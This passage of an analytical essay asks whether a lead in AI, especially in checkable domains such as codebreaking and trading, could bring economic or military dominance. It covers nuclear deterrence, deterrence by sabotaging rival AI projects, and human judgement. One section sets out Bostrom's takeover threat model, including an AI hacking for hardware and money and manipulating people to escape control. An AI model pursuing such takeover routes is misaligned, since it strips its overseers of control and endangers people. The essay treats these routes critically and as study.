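A single company would have an even harder task. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals were nine months from catching up in AI, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in that time, reaching $512 trillion. The essay originally put the doubling time at about a year, though Davidson later thought faster growth was more plausible.

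The argument that a technical lead becomes economic dominance assumes AI that can do all cognitive and physical work. If AI is superhuman only in checkable domains, an economy can't turn extra output into more nurses, managers or diplomats, so a bigger economy would not automatically grow faster.

A delay in adopting AI could still matter more if growth sped up for some other reason. The funder Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists starting down a hill, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. Suppose a rival is 93 days behind, the lag that Raschka measured for open-weight models. If both economies grow by 2% a year, the leader's is about 0.5% larger. At 30% a year it is about 7% larger, and if output doubles every month it is about eight times as large.

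### Revenue, growth and productivity in 2026

Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). A source told Reuters that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $40 billion by August, according to a CNBC figure repeated in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026).

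Even so, $121 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion. Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from roughly 40% a month in early 2026 to about 8% a month between July and October. At 8% a month, its revenue would pass half of today's world output in about seven years, which is a good reason to expect growth to slow further. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

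Anthropic is already reinvesting on a large scale, as in RAND's model. EconoTimes reports that it has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current annualised revenue. If sales keep growing, the new hardware could extend its lead. If they don't, the company will owe money for capacity it can't use profitably.

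The effect on the wider American economy is harder to judge, because building a data centre adds to output before the AI inside it has produced anything. The IMF (2026) wrote in March that AI-related investment accounted for a large share of American growth, which would have been markedly weaker without it. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while construction and manufacturing were falling behind.

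Productivity is a better test of whether AI is helping people produce more. The IMF left open whether AI spending was a short-lived bubble or the start of a lasting rise in productivity, like the one information technology brought in the 1990s. Companies may need years to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electric motors, so any gain could come well after the investment.

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth are far below what a hundredfold gap would require. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates from 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year (Goldman Sachs economists) or 2.8 (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek). If only one country received that boost, after 20 years it would be roughly 35% to 75% ahead of a rival that started at a similar size. That would be a large advantage, but rivals would probably receive some of the boost too.

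### Making money by trading

A compute-rich actor could use its best model to trade in financial markets instead of selling the model. Trading is partly checkable because each strategy can be scored by its profit. But luck has a large effect on profit, and a strategy that worked last year may fail this year.

Traders who bet more often can tell skill from luck sooner. Suppose a strategy wins 51% of its bets, and each bet wins or loses the same amount. It takes about 10,000 independent bets before the expected profit is twice the typical random variation. A firm that trades thousands of times a day can make that many bets within days. An investor who makes one large bet a week would need almost 200 years.

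Computers can test strategies on past prices, but a wide search will find some that worked by chance. If 10,000 worthless strategies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking excellent, about ten of them will. More compute makes this problem worse unless the trader has fresh data to test the winners on. Nobody can generate more histories of the 2008 financial crisis to train on.

Even a real pattern may disappear once traders exploit it. If a share reliably rises on Fridays, people will buy it on Thursday until the Friday gain is gone. Trading strategies differ in this way from proofs, which stay correct when rivals learn of them. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included two Nobel laureates, made large profits for several years by betting that unusual price differences would narrow. In 1998 they widened instead, while other firms with similar positions were selling,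 and the fund lost about $4.6 billion in a few months. Its managers needed to judge when past results had stopped being a good guide.

The size of the market limits profits too, since a large buyer pushes up the price it pays. The most successful example of computerised trading is probably the Medallion Fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return at about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. At that rate, $10 billion would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years. But Renaissance kept the fund at roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits, because its strategies couldn't absorb much more money. The fund made a little over $100 billion from trading in those three decades, about a quarter more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026.

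## From technical lead to military dominance

A state that can't outgrow its rivals might still hope to defeat them. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

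The coalition's advantages included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, to produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and even a few months might be enough.

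*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those weapons too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure might give its owner subnuclear dominance, while sensors that revealed every submarine in the ocean might help create a strategic monopoly.

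The Gulf War is weaker evidence that technology alone can bring military dominance than it seems from the casualty figures. The coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the region, then bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war began. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology did so much damage because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. AI that is superhuman only in checkable domains might help design better tank sights, but an army would still have to train its tank crews.

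### Four routes to a military advantage

Better weapons are the most direct route from a technical lead to military dominance. Engineers can simulate a missile's range or a drone's endurance, then measure it with a prototype. But they can't find out until a war how well the weapon works when tired crews use it against an enemy trying to make it fail.

The Mark 14 torpedo shows how misleading tests can be. The US Navy tested it sparingly before the Second World War because torpedoes were expensive, and used practice warheads lighter than the real ones. In combat the torpedoes ran about three metres too deep, and many exploded too early or not at all. Submarine crews reported failures within weeks of America's entry into the war, but the navy did not fix all the faults until late 1943.

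The advantage from breaking an enemy's ciphers is easier to verify, because a key either decrypts a message or doesn't. But the codebreaker can't be sure that the message is true, that the enemy will stick to the plan it describes, or that acting on it won't reveal that the cipher is broken.

Disabling an enemy's networks is harder to test in advance. An attacker can try malicious software on a copy of the target, but the copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the target. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly tested it on the type of centrifuge Iran used. Stuxnet seems to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukrainian forces found other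 ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that commanders who suspect an enemy cyberattack has penetrated their systems will also be less confident that any complex operation will work. If both sides have this worry, they may be slower to start a war.

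The fourth route is faster planning, since computers can accurately score some kinds of plans. Moving an army is largely a scheduling problem. During the build-up to the Gulf War, American planners used an AI program called DART to schedule the movement of up to 50,000 vehicles, loads and people at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI.

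*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), says that looking further ahead than an opponent could also help in battle. Suppose a move looks good for six steps but leads to disaster on the eighth. A planner who can see ten steps ahead can lure an opponent who sees only six into making that move. This works if the planner knows which moves are possible and what they lead to, as in chess. In war, however, an enemy may do something that the planner's model leaves out.

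An enemy can also choose at random. Fearon gives the example of a general who decides where to attack by tossing coins in private. If there are four equally likely lines of attack, even a perfect planner has only a one-in-four chance of guessing the right one before the general gives the order.

### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, is the closest historical parallel to an actor with abundant computing power and a lead in a checkable domain. Germany enciphered much of its radio traffic with Enigma machines, and the army's version had about 159 quintillion possible settings. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939.

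The British codebreakers searched for each day's settings with machines called bombes, which Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved. The codebreakers first guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the standard opening of a weather report. The bombe then ran through the rotor positions and rejected those inconsistent with the guess. The staff tried the few that remained, and the right one turned the message into German.

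By the end of World War II, Britain had about 200 bombes and the US Navy had more than 100. Bletchley Park also had ten Colossus machines, early electronic computers used against Lorenz, the German high command's cipher. Germany had no comparable codebreaking machinery.

| German traffic | When Bletchley Park could read it |
|---|---|
| Air force Enigma | Regularly from May 1940 |
| Atlantic U-boat Enigma | From mid-1941 to January 1942, then from December 1942, with interruptions until the later part of 1943 |
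| High command Lorenz | Some from 1942, and much more from 1944 with Colossus |

The gap in 1942 began when the U-boats added a fourth rotor to their machines, which gave the bombes 26 times as many positions to search. The codebreakers could read the messages again mainly because British sailors recovered code documents from a sinking submarine, U-559, in October. Faster American bombes made codebreaking more reliable in 1943, so computing power helped most once the codebreakers had the documents.

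In 1941, Bletchley Park could read the U-boats' messages, so the Admiralty could steer convoys around the submarines. The German historian Jürgen Rohwer estimated that this saved 1.5 to 2 million tons of shipping in the second half of that year, or roughly 300 ships. U-boats sank about 6 million tons in 1942, nearly three times as much as in 1941, partly because Bletchley Park lost the ability to read their Enigma messages. Germany also had many more U-boats by then, the United States at first let merchant ships sail along its coast without convoys, and German codebreakers were reading a British cipher used for convoys.

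Breaking the U-boat cipher again did not bring immediate relief either. Allied losses in March 1943 were among the worst of the war. The Allies gained the upper hand that spring by combining intelligence with more escort ships, small aircraft carriers, long-range aircraft and better radar. They sank about 40 U-boats in May, and Germany withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. During the war, American shipyards also built more than 2,700 simple cargo ships called Liberty ships.

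Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years. His estimate assumes that the Allies would otherwise have had to postpone the Normandy landings for a long time. It is probably too high, because the Soviet army was already advancing and the United States had an atomic bomb by July 1945. The historian W. J. R. Gardner also gives codebreaking less credit for the victory in the Atlantic.

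The Allies had to use the messages they decrypted without revealing that they could read them. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent an aircraft to fly over it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. German investigators repeatedly reviewed Enigma and concluded that it was secure. The advantage therefore lasted about five years, although replacing the cipher could have ended it much sooner.

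Good intelligence did not guarantee good results. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew the main features of the German airborne attack in advance and still lost the island. In December 1944 Germany surprised the Allies in the Ardennes, partly because its forces avoided using radio and the Allied commanders did not expect an attack.

Decrypts did make one part of strategy, deception, easier to check. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies tried to convince Germany that their main attack would come near Calais, and intercepted messages showed that German commanders believed it. The Allies still had to invent the deception themselves, and they needed an army and thousands of ships to take advantage of it.

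### Adopting what others invent

An inventor may also fail to make the best use of an invention. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and at first thought of carriers as a way to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

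Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An air force run by fighter pilots will resist a new way of fighting that threatens their status. Militaries can adopt commercial technology more easily than secret military technology, so AI built for businesses may give its first military users only a short lead. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

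A country can adopt technology much faster when it is at war. Ukraine had almost no drone industry in early 2022 but made more than a million drones in 2024. Its soldiers could tell manufacturers within days what had worked in combat, and a country at peace can't get that feedback.

Numbers also limit the value of better weapons. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which everyone can aim at any enemy. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and a and b the rates at which each of their members destroys enemies. Then

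rate of change of A = −bB

rate of change of B = −aA.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force wins a fight to the finish if its effectiveness per soldier, multiplied by the square of its size, is greater than the enemy's. A force outnumbered three to one must be nine times as effective per soldier just to match its enemy. If AI doubled the effectiveness of every weapon a force had, that force could match an enemy only about 1.4 times its size. The model simplifies real battles, but it shows why a country with slightly worse drones and far more of them can win.

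Expanding production can take years even when the design is old. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American factories made about 14,000 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. Ukraine later fired that many in two or three days when fighting was heavy. By mid-2025 American output had roughly tripled but was still far short of the goal of 100,000 a month. AI might improve a factory's layout, but someone would still have to build the factory, and the army would have to fight with its existing stocks in the meantime.

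### Why a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect

A nuclear-armed state can deter an invasion even if it would lose on the battlefield. Fearon compares conflicts between conventional powers to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace make a similar argument in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They point out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but little power to force it to do anything it strongly opposes.

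This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to remove it by destroying all the weapons, cutting them off from the leaders who command them, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, which blocks radar, and they make very little noise. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them, but defenders could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noise as a decoy. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, but never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

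China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks, and AI may make these easier to find by searching huge numbers of satellite images. Half an hour after a satellite loses sight of a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 55 square kilometres, so faster analysis makes the truck much easier to hit. But doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, and its crew can also use tunnels, netting and decoys. Winter-Levy notes that many of these defences don't require advanced technology.

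Command networks may be more vulnerable, and Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten deterrence. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

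Missile defence has to work within about half an hour, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state could also bypass the defences by using an underwater drone or smuggling a bomb into a port.

The podcast's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), considers an attack that is 95% effective. It would leave a rival that had 300 nuclear missiles with about 15. The table shows how reliable each part of the attack would have to be, assuming that each missile's destruction is independent of the others.

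| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

The assumption of independence matters a great deal because an AI that mistakes one kind of decoy for a real launcher may make the same mistake everywhere. One undetected submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

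An attacker would also find it very hard to know which row of the table applied. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The attacker could test missiles and sensors separately, but could not rehearse the whole attack on the real submarines, trucks and command posts. Testing malicious software on a rival's nuclear network might itself start a war.

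Suppose an AI nevertheless told a president that the whole attack had a 95% chance of leaving no survivors. The president would be accepting a 1 in 20 chance of nuclear retaliation. Compared with not attacking, the attack would be a good bet only if retaliation were less than 19 times as bad as success was good. The president would also have to trust the 95% estimate, which nobody could check.

Some people think a strike could matter even if it left some missiles intact. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing 20. By this reasoning, an AI that reduced the number of surviving missiles from 30 to three could make American threats more credible. Many academics reply that even a few nuclear explosions would be unacceptable. Winter-Levy calls this a political question that technology can't settle.

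### Whether cheap engineering could change this

A more worrying possibility is that AI makes the necessary equipment cheap enough to build in huge quantities. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The attacker can then overwhelm the defence by buying more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defending becomes cheaper than attacking.

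Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, reducing the expected deaths in an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

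A tenfold saving looks difficult. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development account for 28–48% of spending, administration and sales for 21–22%, and production and launches for 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. The interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, more than the missile it has to stop. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

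Pimpale's partial answer is that design and testing account for most of the price of many components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the argument also depends on the rival's costs staying high while the leader builds everything. If rivals are months behind in AI, as they were in 2026, they will soon be able to make cheap missiles and decoys too.

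Much faster scientific progress could still create a dangerous period. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on underwater sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the science would be about 50 years beyond the level navies had expected by the time America's new Columbia-class submarines are due to retire. But a navy would need years to build the sensors and place them in the ocean, where a rival could see them and respond. Better analysis of existing data would be harder to notice, and Winter-Levy thinks it could give a state a temporary advantage its rivals don't know about.

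### Fear of a first strike

A state may act dangerously because it fears a disarming strike, whether or not its rival could carry one out. Suppose a country has 200 missiles and believes an attack would leave it with ten. In a crisis, it has a strong reason to launch before it loses the other 190. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of experts, warns that AI could create this pressure to use weapons or lose them.

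Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, likewise expect states to take large risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. A worried government could spread out its launchers, let junior officers order a launch, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. These measures would make retaliation harder to prevent, but they would also raise the risk of starting a war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A policy of launching automatically on such a warning would have left him no time to make that judgment.

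Reassuring a rival is difficult when the threat is software. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, but a government can't show that it lacks a secret algorithm for finding submarines. A public claim to be close to a decisive advantage might therefore frighten rivals even if it were false.

Pruet and colleagues point out that a lagging state has little reason to attack if its rival's advantage grows slowly, because it can adapt and would lose more by fighting. But if the lagging state expects a sudden and permanent defeat, attacking first may seem less bad than waiting.

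### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this fear to deter states. They argue that a great power will stop a rival's AI project if it can, rather than let the rival gain a strategic monopoly or risk losing control of a very powerful AI. Each power must therefore expect sabotage if it attempts such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the relationship between the leading powers.

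A state could start by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that cyberattacks would usually be enough, and that burying a large data centre to protect it would be very expensive and take several times as long as building an ordinary one.

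They recommend several ways to stop this from becoming a wider war. States should make clear in advance what they would attack and how. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, and governments should agree not to fortify them. Inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a project follows the rules, would help states tell a dangerous project from a service that answers customers' questions.

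An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a training run becomes dangerous gradually, and states may disagree about when it has gone too far. A state that is bad at spying may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that covert attacks are also hard to trace, which makes them harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

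Sabotage is also better suited to stopping a long training run than a short search with an existing model. OpenAI's agents proved their Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours, and a rival would have little time to notice a similarly short search for a way into its command network. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early enough. Once a company has trained a sufficiently capable model, it can keep copies elsewhere, and destroying the original data centre won't remove them.

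## The need for judgement about strategy and people

A state considering sabotage has to decide how dangerous its rival's project is, when to act, which allies to warn and what it might offer instead. The leader in AI faces similar choices about how to use its lead. People who doubt that skill in checkable domains is enough for dominance argue that a technical advantage leads to victory only if the leader chooses its aims, timing, allies and concessions well, and that opponents adapt to those choices. They can accept that better codebreaking and weapons are very valuable and still argue that poor choices can waste them.

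Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 is a good example. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, head of the German naval staff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of merchant shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. From February to June the submarines sank more than that a month on average. But the United States entered the war in April, largely because of the campaign, Britain began sending merchant ships in convoys, and Germany lost the war the following year.

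The navy chose a measurable target and met it, but it misjudged people. It underestimated how readily the British would adapt and how much American help would matter. A better submarine would have sunk more ships but would not have corrected either error.

### From an advantage to a victory

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four steps to benefiting from superior AI in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026). An actor has to develop AI, deploy it, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and then turn that advantage into profit, military success or another worthwhile result. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all four would succeed about 41% of the time. If development were certain to succeed, that figure would rise only to 51%.

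Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. AI's contribution can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. Superhuman skill can give no advantage at all, even in simple games. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw between any two careful players, so a perfect player does no better against a careful opponent than another careful player would. In chess, a perfect player with only a king left will lose to a club player who still has a queen.

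Greater ability can even be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly can't steer will win, because the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Lohn expects AI to provide only a few decisive advantages, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and opponents' countermeasures. One side's AI may also be only slightly better than the other's, and only briefly.

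Even an actor with a decisive advantage needs a theory of victory. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic* (2024) says researchers at RAND define this as a causal explanation of why one's own side will win. Lohn describes six kinds, including cooperation, dominance and denial. The RAND researchers list five for a war with China: dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost imposition. The table covers cooperation and the five RAND theories, with an example of what a leader would have to judge in each case.

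| Theory of victory | How it is supposed to work | What the leader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Both sides gain more by sharing than by fighting | Whether the partner will keep the bargain |
| Dominance | The opponent can no longer resist | Whether it has a hidden way to strike back |
| Denial | The opponent sees that it can't achieve its aim | What its aim really is |
| Devaluing | The prize stops being worth the fight | Why the opponent wants it |
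| Brinkmanship | The opponent backs down for fear of a wider war | How much risk it will accept |
| Cost imposition | Fighting on costs the opponent more than winning is worth | How much its leaders are willing to lose |

Skill in checkable domains could help with all of these, since decrypted messages may reveal what an opponent wants. But every entry in the right-hand column is about other people's intentions, and even the opponent's leaders may not know how much they will accept until a crisis.

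The RAND researchers also stressed that limiting one's aims in a war lowers the risk of escalation. An actor that wants complete domination can't follow this advice, and it gives its opponents the strongest possible reason to resist. Lohn notes that dominance has nonetheless been the main approach to AI for both the American government and American companies.

A leader also has to judge which assets will be valuable. Daniels and Chang argued in a 2021 report for CSET that major innovations change the value of what countries already own, as railways did with the materials for steel. A country that uses AI only to do its existing tasks a little better may therefore overlook larger changes in what makes a country powerful.

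### Why cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues on economic grounds that people remain important in war. According to Georgia Tech's summary, the paper divides a decision into four parts: data about a situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper.

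The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference between prediction and judgement with an umbrella. An AI may predict the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying one. If carrying it causes someone 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 5, it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 20%. If getting wet causes someone else only 2 units, their threshold is 50%. With a 30% chance of rain, only the first person should take an umbrella, and a better forecast wouldn't determine how much either of them minds getting wet.

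When one of two things that people use together becomes cheaper, the other usually becomes more valuable, as cheap printers increased the demand for ink. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this to war, arguing that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Both are harder to get in war than in commerce, because enemies hide or falsify data, and ministers, generals and allies often disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars involving AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy. An enemy may also find it easier to confuse the people making the judgements than to defeat the AI systems.

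More recent military writing supports part of this. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) say AI writes code well partly because examples are plentiful and results are easy to check, and they consider the shortage of good data on warfighting a fundamental limitation. They think armed forces need a good enough model in the right place more than they need the newest one. Ukraine, for example, protected its drones from Russian jamming with software that locks onto a target in the camera image, so the drone doesn't need a radio link for the last part of its flight. Expensive weapons had used this technique since the 1970s, and Ukraine's advantage came from seeing where a cheap version would help.

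The economic argument's weakness is that it dates from 2022, when most military AI made predictions from past data and people did the rest. Current models also propose plans, compare them and carry them out. Easier prediction makes human judgement more valuable only while people judge better than machines.

### Bostrom's superpowers and strategic skill

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each superpower is for, and the table's right-hand column applies the idea of a checker to each.

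| Superpower | Use | Is there a cheap checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable | For code and small experiments |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Rarely |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control | Only in short trials |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware and money | Yes |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance | For designs that a simulator models well |
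| Economic productivity | Earning money | Profit, but it is slow and noisy |

An AI that is superhuman only in checkable domains would probably have what Bostrom calls the hacking superpower and parts of three others. He thought a few narrow skills might be enough, since an AI that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills. He also argued that an actor with strong skills in only a few areas could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But that argument assumes the actor is a "wise singleton", meaning it is patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents. A compute-rich actor would still need good judgement and an absence of rivals.

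The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared than during the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth had brought no such gain in power. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth, and another replied that governments would close the electronic markets first. If people insisted on paper contracts and face-to-face trading, superhuman skill at electronic trading would stop being useful just before it brought dominance.

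A later LessWrong post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which would be better at pursuing real-world goals than the most capable human teams. The post names three skills such agents would need: predicting people and groups, social skills such as persuasion and building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over several years. Chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills.

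The post argues that AI agents won't threaten humanity's existence until they at least match people at strategy. An agent with strategic skill could make up for many other weaknesses by paying or persuading people to help. Poor strategic judgement is harder to make up for, because an AI that can prove any theorem but can't judge whom to trust has no obvious way to hire people with good judgement.

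In the comments, readers objected that people with AI tools would also become better strategists, so the standard would keep rising. The post's author agreed, but thought AI agents could use most of the same tools. Another commenter expected agents with good strategic reasoning to have only a limited advantage at first, because people would be using AI tools too. The objection matters more for a state or company than for an AI acting alone, because a state or company already has people to do the strategy.

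### Leaving the judgement to people

The main reply to all these arguments is that people can supply the judgement and use AI for the technique. A compute-rich actor's rivals also have only human strategists, so ordinary judgement combined with much better tools may be enough to give it an advantage.

A simple model helps to test this. Suppose an AI proposes n plans whose true quality follows a bell curve, and people choose the one that looks best to them. Let ρ be the correlation between how good a plan looks and how good it really is. On average, the chosen plan is

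ρ × m(n)

standard deviations better than a typical plan, where m(n) is the average for the best of n plans. With a perfect checker ρ is 1, and with a blind guess it is 0.

| Number of plans | Perfect checker (ρ = 1) | Good judgement (ρ = 0.7) | Poor judgement (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

People with good judgement choosing from ten plans do slightly better than people with poor judgement choosing from a thousand. The second group will also be badly overconfident, since their favourite plan will look 3.24 standard deviations better than average when it is only 0.97 better. But if both sides judge equally well, the side with more plans does better. The reply is therefore partly right. Human judgement is enough for the leader to gain something from its compute, but a rival with less compute and better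 strategists may gain as much.

Experiments in which people and AI work together give some support to this division of labour. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If AI stays worse than people at strategy, people should therefore be able to use its advice well.

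Chess shows how such a partnership can end. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. They won mainly because they were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little. However, chess has a perfect checker, because its rules determine who has won, so the same may not happen in areas without one.

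Good strategists may also decide not to use an advantage. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the people directing its policy had just won a world war. The Soviet Union still imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded with an airlift. It had only about 50 bombs at the time, and a larger arsenal might have had more effect. But more bombs would not have removed American leaders' concern for allies within reach of the Soviet army or their reluctance to destroy cities again so soon.

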